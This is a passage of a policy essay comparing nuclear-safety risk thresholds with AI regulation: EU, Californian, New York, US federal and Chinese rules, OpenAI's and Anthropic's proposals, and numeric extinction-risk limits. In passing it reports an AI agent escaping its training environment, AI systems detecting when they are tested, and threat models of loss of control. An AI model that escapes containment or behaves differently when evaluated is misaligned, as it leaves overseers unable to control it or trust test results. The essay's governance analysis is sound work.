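European Union law gives a public authority more power over these decisions than any American law does. The AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice published in July 2025 describes how they can comply. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about 1,000 participants, and the European Commission and a board of member states' representatives found it adequate.

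The code requires each company that signs it to write its own criteria for accepting systemic risk. For each risk, the company normally defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's present level. Estimates of probability are optional. The company explains why its criteria keep risk acceptable, allows a safety margin for error, and goes ahead only if the model meets the criteria. Four risks always need this treatment: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

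Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show another way that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission could therefore reject a company's criteria as too lenient, and a series of such decisions might establish a European level of tolerable risk. Officials would have set that level case by case, as the NRC does with adequate protection, without a vote in the Parliament.

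### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The law does not set a probability above which such a risk becomes unacceptable. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework, but no state official approves a model before release.

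California came closer to a general standard in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill to bar the release of any model posing an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature included a similar ban in the RAISE Act in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the Act only with amendments that removed the ban and brought the Act close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027. An "unreasonable risk" standard, like the NRC's "no undue risk", contains no number, but it would have let a court or an attorney general tell a developer that its own threshold was too lenient.

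| Arrangement | Who adopted it | Severity it specifies | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | The company's board | Threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems | Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, or in some cases the board and Trust |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | The company | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Its leaders |
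| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | The company | Severe harm, without a figure | Its governance bodies |
| EU AI Act and code | Parliament and governments (Act), independent experts (code) | Four kinds of risk, without a death toll | The company, or the European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Legislature and governor | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | The company |

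### Bills in Congress and rules in China

The United States has no federal law on tolerable AI risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes many bills but little progress towards enacting any. In June 2026 lawmakers proposed the Great American AI Act, under which developers would identify their own risk thresholds and private auditors would check their compliance. A centre in the Commerce Department would license the auditors, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* points out that no federal agency could veto a release under the bill.

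The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte put forward in July 2026, comes closer to setting a standard. It uses the same figures as California, 50 people or $1 billion. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. An official appointed by the Commerce Secretary would license auditors to judge whether the largest developers achieve this, and the auditors would propose their own methods. Developers would still set the thresholds in their own frameworks.

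This test would give regulators more guidance than "adequate protection" does, but it would not cap risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an epidemic that kills ten million people. That is 10,000 deaths on average, or $100 billion if an analyst values each life at $10 million. The model would pass if its expected benefits were $200 billion. HSE's tolerability framework, by contrast, sets a level of risk above which no ordinary benefit can justify an activity. The bill's test also depends on forecasts of harms and benefits, both of which would most likely come from developers.

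*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported on 30 November that federal AI legislation had largely stalled but could move once Democrats take control of Congress in January. Democrats may still face resistance from the White House.

China's regulators can block a model's public release. Rules that the Cyberspace Administration and other government bodies issued in 2023 require companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The rules mostly govern the content a model may produce. Official guidance from September 2025 also covers loss of control over AI, but the guidance is voluntary and sets no tolerable probability of such a loss.

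### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

In late November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people.

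Altman and Brockman would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

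*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI's proposal does not set a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty. Altman and Brockman want shared rules because a cautious company may otherwise fall behind. They say OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, at "a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped its closed training environment.

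Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity or the closely related "pretraining loss". It misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily manipulate it, and it would push them towards reinforcement learning. This is a later stage of training, not measured by perplexity, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while making its models much more capable.

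Even a perfect measure of capability would not establish how much risk is tolerable. Limiting perplexity is like limiting a reactor's power output, which may well make an accident less harmful but does not show how likely one is. The link to monitoring is the better part of the proposal because it makes progress depend on a safeguard that people might be able to test. But in Pachocki's version, as Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt the limits individually, so no one outside the company could hold it to them.

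Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and government control of the overall pace. Amodei thinks the danger depends on how carefully people build AI, so it is wrong to picture it as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He is right that developers can change the risk, but so can reactor designers, and HSE set limits partly to make them reduce it. In September 2025 Amodei estimated a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly", but he did not say what chance would be low enough to accept.

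OpenAI has long held that the public should decide how much AI risk is tolerable. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for people around the world to decide the bounds for AI systems democratically, but acknowledged that the company did not yet know how to arrange this. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman again left society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

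### What the public would accept

Pollsters have more often asked people whether companies should build very powerful AI than what chance of disaster they would tolerate. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. About 64 percent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or at least not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported fast development with little regulation.

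The result is clear evidence that few respondents were content with how companies were developing AI, but weaker evidence of how much risk they would accept. The 64 percent includes both people who would never allow superhuman AI and people who would allow it once it was "proven safe", which could mean anything from no risk to a risk as low as that of flying.

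## What the nuclear record offers to decisions on AI risk

Other industries have had to define "safe" numerically, and some writers on AI would adopt their limits. Others would instead adopt the procedure, in which a public body sets the limit and developers have to prove that they meet it. Sceptics doubt that anyone can calculate AI risk well enough for a limit to mean much.

### Borrowing the numbers

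*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online essay, collects risk limits from about ten fields. Leaving out earthquakes, American standards aim for a yearly chance of sudden, widespread collapse of about 1 in 1.4 million for an ordinary home or office and 1 in 10 million for a hospital. A fault that would destroy an airliner must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. A rocket launch may expose the most endangered member of the public to at most a 1 in a million chance of harm. The essay concludes that many people accept chances of human extinction far above the limits that protect individual lives.

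The author does not want regulators to copy a figure from the list because this could lead to "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments". The author thinks caution matters more than a precise estimate. The list is a good challenge to anyone who would refuse to work in a building with a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing but would accept the same chance of extinction. It is less useful for choosing a limit, because engineers set these figures per flight hour, per launch or per building, and never for an event that could kill everyone.

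The physicist Adrian Kent tried to derive a limit for the acceptable risk of destroying the Earth long before the current debate on AI. Some people had feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, might create a form of matter that would consume the planet. One group of physicists argued from astronomical evidence that the chance over ten years was below 1 in 50 million, and called this safe. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that chance by the world's population, then six billion, and got an average of 120 deaths. He thought nobody would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, though he stressed that 1 in 50 million was an upper bound and the true risk might be zero.

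Kent then looked for a limit consistent with existing policy. British guidelines on radioactive waste capped the yearly chance of an accident that would typically kill about five people at 1 in a million. If the limit must fall in proportion to the number of deaths, the yearly chance of an accident that kills everyone has to be well below 1 in 1,000 trillion. Counting the people who would never be born made the limit another ten million times stricter.

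Kent considered the objections that such a limit ignores the benefits of research and might stop a great deal of it. He also considered the view that any new danger is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural ones, such as the roughly 1 in 100 million yearly chance of a ten-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth. He accepted part of the argument about benefits, but replied that anyone who relies on it should call the risk justified, not negligible. His main complaint was that scientists had been choosing the limit as they went along. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first test if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the relevant physics, suggested Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head".

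### Nuclear limits when everyone is at risk

If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's yearly risk of dying in it equals the yearly chance that it happens. The American objective for prompt death would then allow a chance of 5 in 10 million a year, and the British limit for a member of the public would allow 1 in 10,000. With eight billion people alive, that is an average of 4,000 deaths a year under the American objective and 800,000 under the British limit.

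Neither regulator intended this. They wrote these limits for people living near one plant, and distance protects almost everyone else. A limit on individual risk does not depend on how many people share the risk, so it is the wrong nuclear measure to apply to extinction.

A limit on societal risk does better. The NRC's advisory committee proposed one in 1980 that multiplied the frequency of each accident by its early deaths raised to the power 1.2. The upper limit works out to two weighted deaths for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what one large reactor generates in a year. If every death counted equally, an accident that killed eight billion people could have a yearly chance of at most 1 in 4 billion. With the exponent of 1.2, those deaths count as about 765 billion, and the limit falls to 1 in 380 billion.

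| Rule | Highest yearly chance of an event that kills everyone | Average deaths a year at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| British limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| British benchmark for new nuclear stations | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| American objective for prompt death | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 |
| 1980 committee's limit, deaths counted equally | 1 in 4 billion | 2 |
| 1980 committee's limit, with the power of 1.2 | 1 in 380 billion | 0.02 |
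| Kent's limit, from British policy on radioactive waste | 1 in 1,000 trillion | 0.000008 |

The strictest limit in the table is 100 billion times lower than the loosest, although all of them come from rules or proposals on nuclear safety. A demand to hold AI to nuclear standards therefore doesn't settle how strict the limit should be until someone chooses the measure. That measure could also weight large accidents more heavily than those in the table do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) mentions a Dutch rule that uses the square of the number of deaths. The American committee had rejected raising deaths to the power of 2 or 3 because this would have ruled out many dams and chemical stores near cities.

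Published estimates of the danger from AI are far above most of these limits. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding prediction record) put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent. The median AI expert said 3 percent. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future, within 100 years. Spread evenly over each period, these estimates come to about 1 in 20,000, 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 2,000 a year.

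The superforecasters' estimate is about 100 times the American objective but within the British limit. The other two estimates exceed both. A regulator applying the British limit would therefore first have to decide which estimate to believe. All three are opinions given before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026. Averaging the risk over time also hides the possibility that most of the danger falls within a few years. Amodei's more recent 25 percent can't be converted because he gave no period and his phrase "really, really badly" need not mean extinction.

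### Borrowing the procedure

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a study by Behrens and Özcan for the International Center for Future Generations, compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. It finds that in the other four industries, government agencies define acceptable risk, companies have to prove that their products meet the standard, and inspectors keep checking. AI companies define both the acceptable level of risk and how to measure it, which the study calls "an inversion" of good practice. In one of its examples, based on company policies in late 2024, Anthropic would have stopped developing a model that could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, while OpenAI promised only to hold back its release.

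The comparison overstates how binding the nuclear procedure was. Behrens and Özcan write that the NRC requires operators to keep core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000, but the commissioners treated that figure as a benchmark and refused to base licensing decisions on it. The study's observation that many industries got their limits late, often after a disaster, is better supported. For example, Congress passed a law on the safety of federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed.

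Koessler and colleagues set out the case for and against risk thresholds in AI. A threshold stated as a probability and severity of harm refers directly to what people want to avoid. It lets a developer compare very different dangers and focus on reducing risk where its effort helps most. Fixing the threshold in advance also makes it harder for the developer to justify a little more risk once a valuable model is ready. However, nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably, and choosing the threshold means making contested trade-offs between harms and benefits. A company that must stay below a threshold also has a reason to produce a low estimate.

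Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds for now mainly to choose capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model contributes to an attack killing 1,000 people. Analysts might judge that a model able to guide a novice through every step of making a certain virus would exceed that chance. That ability becomes the capability threshold, and testers check whether models have it. The company doesn't have to calculate each model's risk, but the threshold is only as good as the analysts' judgement. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set the acceptable level of risk.

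Developers have mostly skipped that first step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company a score of 7 percent for how it sets its risk tolerance, because its framework contains capability thresholds but doesn't state how much risk those thresholds are meant to allow. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), mature industries usually compare the risk that remains after precautions with a stable baseline, while AI developers increasingly judge marginal risk, the risk added to a baseline they choose. A 10 percent increase looks small, but if each release adds that much to the risk from the models already available, the total is 2.6 times as high after ten releases.

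*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports that several experts doubted companies would stop development after crossing a threshold, because of competition. That is a good reason to give an outside body the power to enforce it.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to AI companies setting the acceptable level of risk. They draw on Chauncey Starr, who held that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk, and that experts who also make the decision are a sign of autocracy. They contrast today's AI companies with the "broad democratic deliberations" that they say produced earlier American safety thresholds. Starr's principle is sound, but the NRC's safety goals don't fit that history, since five appointed commissioners chose the figures and Congress never voted on them. Starr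 didn't strictly follow his principle either, since his 1981 safety goal for reactors included a design target of 1 death a year per 100 million people.

### Whether anyone can calculate AI risk

Reactor analysts can list most of a plant's parts and ask how each might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, explains why this works poorly for AI. A general-purpose model has no fixed task, people keep finding new uses for it, and its errors can look like correct answers. The harm usually also depends on what an attacker wants and how well the target is defended.

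Researchers are nonetheless adapting PRA to AI. Wisakanto and colleagues list a system's abilities, knowledge and access to tools, trace how each could lead to harm, and place the result in a broad band rather than giving one probability. Murray and colleagues start with the risk without AI and estimate how much AI adds. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that criminals attempt 100 cyberattacks a year, 1 in 50 succeeds, and each success costs $5 million, for a total of $10 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the total rises to $40 million, so AI adds $30 million a year.

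The method resembles a reactor's event tree and has similar weaknesses. Most current risk models assume that the steps of an attack are independent. Under that assumption, an attack with four steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, works 1 time in 16. But if a single skill of the AI system determines whether all four steps succeed, the attack works half the time. A model with ten uncertain quantities has 45 pairs that might be linked in this way. The inputs are also weak. Benchmarks show that an ability exists, but not how often anyone will use it to do harm, and some AI systems can detect when they are being tested. Once most attackers use AI, researchers will also have no current data on attacks without it for comparison.

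The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals, so the nuclear record offers less guidance on deliberate attacks than its advocates assume. Many of the AI catastrophes that worry governments involve someone trying to cause harm, or a system working against its developers, and the NRC's goals were not written for that kind of danger.

Regulators need not wait for better calculations. Nuclear regulators licensed reactors for about two decades before anyone had carried out a full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how the nuclear industry still combines PRA with the older method of designing against a fixed list of accidents. It proposes a similar combination for AI, with firm guarantees against a few categorically unacceptable events and probabilities for the rest. A regulator could, for example, require a model's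 safeguards to withstand a month of attempts by a team of experts to break them. As with reactors, designing against a fixed list would give no protection against a danger missing from it.

A developer may also have no way to prove that its model is safe. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single project to build AI with general human-level abilities, would have a board set the acceptable risk and require a convincing safety case before each stage. But it says that a watertight case for a very advanced model may be impossible before training. If so, applying the rule strictly would ban training such models. German law accepts that consequence for reactors, and a legislature could do the same for AI, but it should do so knowingly.

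### Regulators, standards and limits

Separating the regulator from the promoter is the easiest nuclear arrangement to copy because it doesn't depend on an estimate of risk. Nobody needs to know the chance of a catastrophe to see that a company's chief executive has a stake in releasing its model. It is harder to find people outside the companies who know enough to regulate them. Japan's regulators knew far less about TEPCO's reactors than the company did, and an AI regulator would depend on developers for access to unreleased models. Governments can be promoters too. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of an arms race with China is already used to justify weaker safety thresholds. The weakness of some nuclear regulators became clear only after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to reform the regulator.

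The first tier of America's two-tier nuclear standard is attractive for AI because it sets a minimum level of protection that companies must provide whatever it costs. The FRONTIER Act before Congress has no such minimum, because it would weigh catastrophic risk against benefits at every level. The second tier, in which the regulator compares costs with benefits, doesn't work when everyone is at risk. At $10 million a life, eight billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion, so a precaution that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth $80 billion, which is more than almost any precaution would cost. But a developer can claim an equal benefit by saying that its model has a one in a million chance of preventing extinction from some other cause. The comparison then depends on two tiny probabilities that nobody can measure. An AI regulator would therefore have to rely mostly on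 the minimum, which the NRC left undefined and raised after an accident had shown what was missing.

Published limits would at least let people challenge a specific figure, as Michael Barnes did when he persuaded HSE to adopt a stricter benchmark for new stations. But the British limits apply to each site, which is tolerable partly because most sites put different people at risk. Every developer of frontier models would put the same eight billion people at risk, so a limit has to cover all developers together. If the world accepted a total risk of 1 in 2 million a year, and ten developers each released four models a year, each model's equal share would be 1 in 80 million. Someone would have to divide up the total, including among companies whose governments did not recognise the limit.

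The duty to reduce risk wherever practicable is easier to apply to AI than the limits on risk are, because a regulator doesn't need to know the total risk to ask why a developer omitted a cheap safeguard.

### Hearings, parliaments and votes

The Sizewell B inquiry sat for 340 days, and Anthropic now publishes a new risk report every three to six months, so nobody could hold such an inquiry into each model. Objectors could instead question developers about a standard that applies to a whole class of models, although the mistakes that cross-examination is good at finding are usually in the details. Some evidence, such as exactly how a model could help make a weapon, would also be dangerous to publish. Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation with tiered disclosure, so that some people see more than others. That keeps some of the scrutiny, but the public would have to trust the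 people who saw the evidence.

Germany's rule that parliament must decide whether to allow a dangerous technology is easier to apply to AI than the Constitutional Court's account of residual risk. Legislators could vote on whether anyone may build systems far more capable than people, and they would not need to estimate the probability of harm to do so. The judges wanted worse harms to be less likely, but they did not say how unlikely the death of everyone would have to be.

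The Bundestag could also change its mind in 2011 because operators can shut a reactor down. If a developer publishes the weights of a model, the numbers that determine how it works, nobody can recall every copy. A parliament may be unable to reverse its first decision on such a model, so the argument for voting early is much stronger than it was for reactors.

A referendum has a different limit. Austrians removed the danger from the Zwentendorf plant by voting against it, but a country that voted against frontier AI would still be exposed to an epidemic made with a foreign model. If American voters approved such models, they would be accepting the risk for everyone else, including children and people not yet born. Supporters of referendums argue that only the people at risk may consent to it, and by that argument no national vote could authorise a chance of human extinction.

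### When every country is a neighbour

The treaties on reactors require governments to consult countries that an accident is likely to affect. The worst AI risks extend to every country, so under the same rule a government planning to license a model would have to consult nearly 200 others. It might also avoid consulting any of them by judging a catastrophe too unlikely, as Britain did with Hinkley Point C. The United States, home to several of the leading AI developers, never ratified the Espoo Convention, which requires such consultation for reactors.

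Consultation did not stop the plant at Astravets, and it would probably not stop an AI model either. If every government had a veto, any one of them could block AI that most of the world wanted. It would be more practical for the few countries where companies can build frontier models to agree on a joint limit and inspect one another's developers, though most of the people at risk would still have no vote.

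Foreigners who can't prevent a nuclear accident can at least claim compensation afterwards, though it rarely covers their full losses. If an AI-assisted epidemic killed ten million people, the loss at $10 million a life would be $100 trillion, nearly a year's output of the world economy. No developer or government could pay that much, and an extinction would leave nobody to claim compensation.
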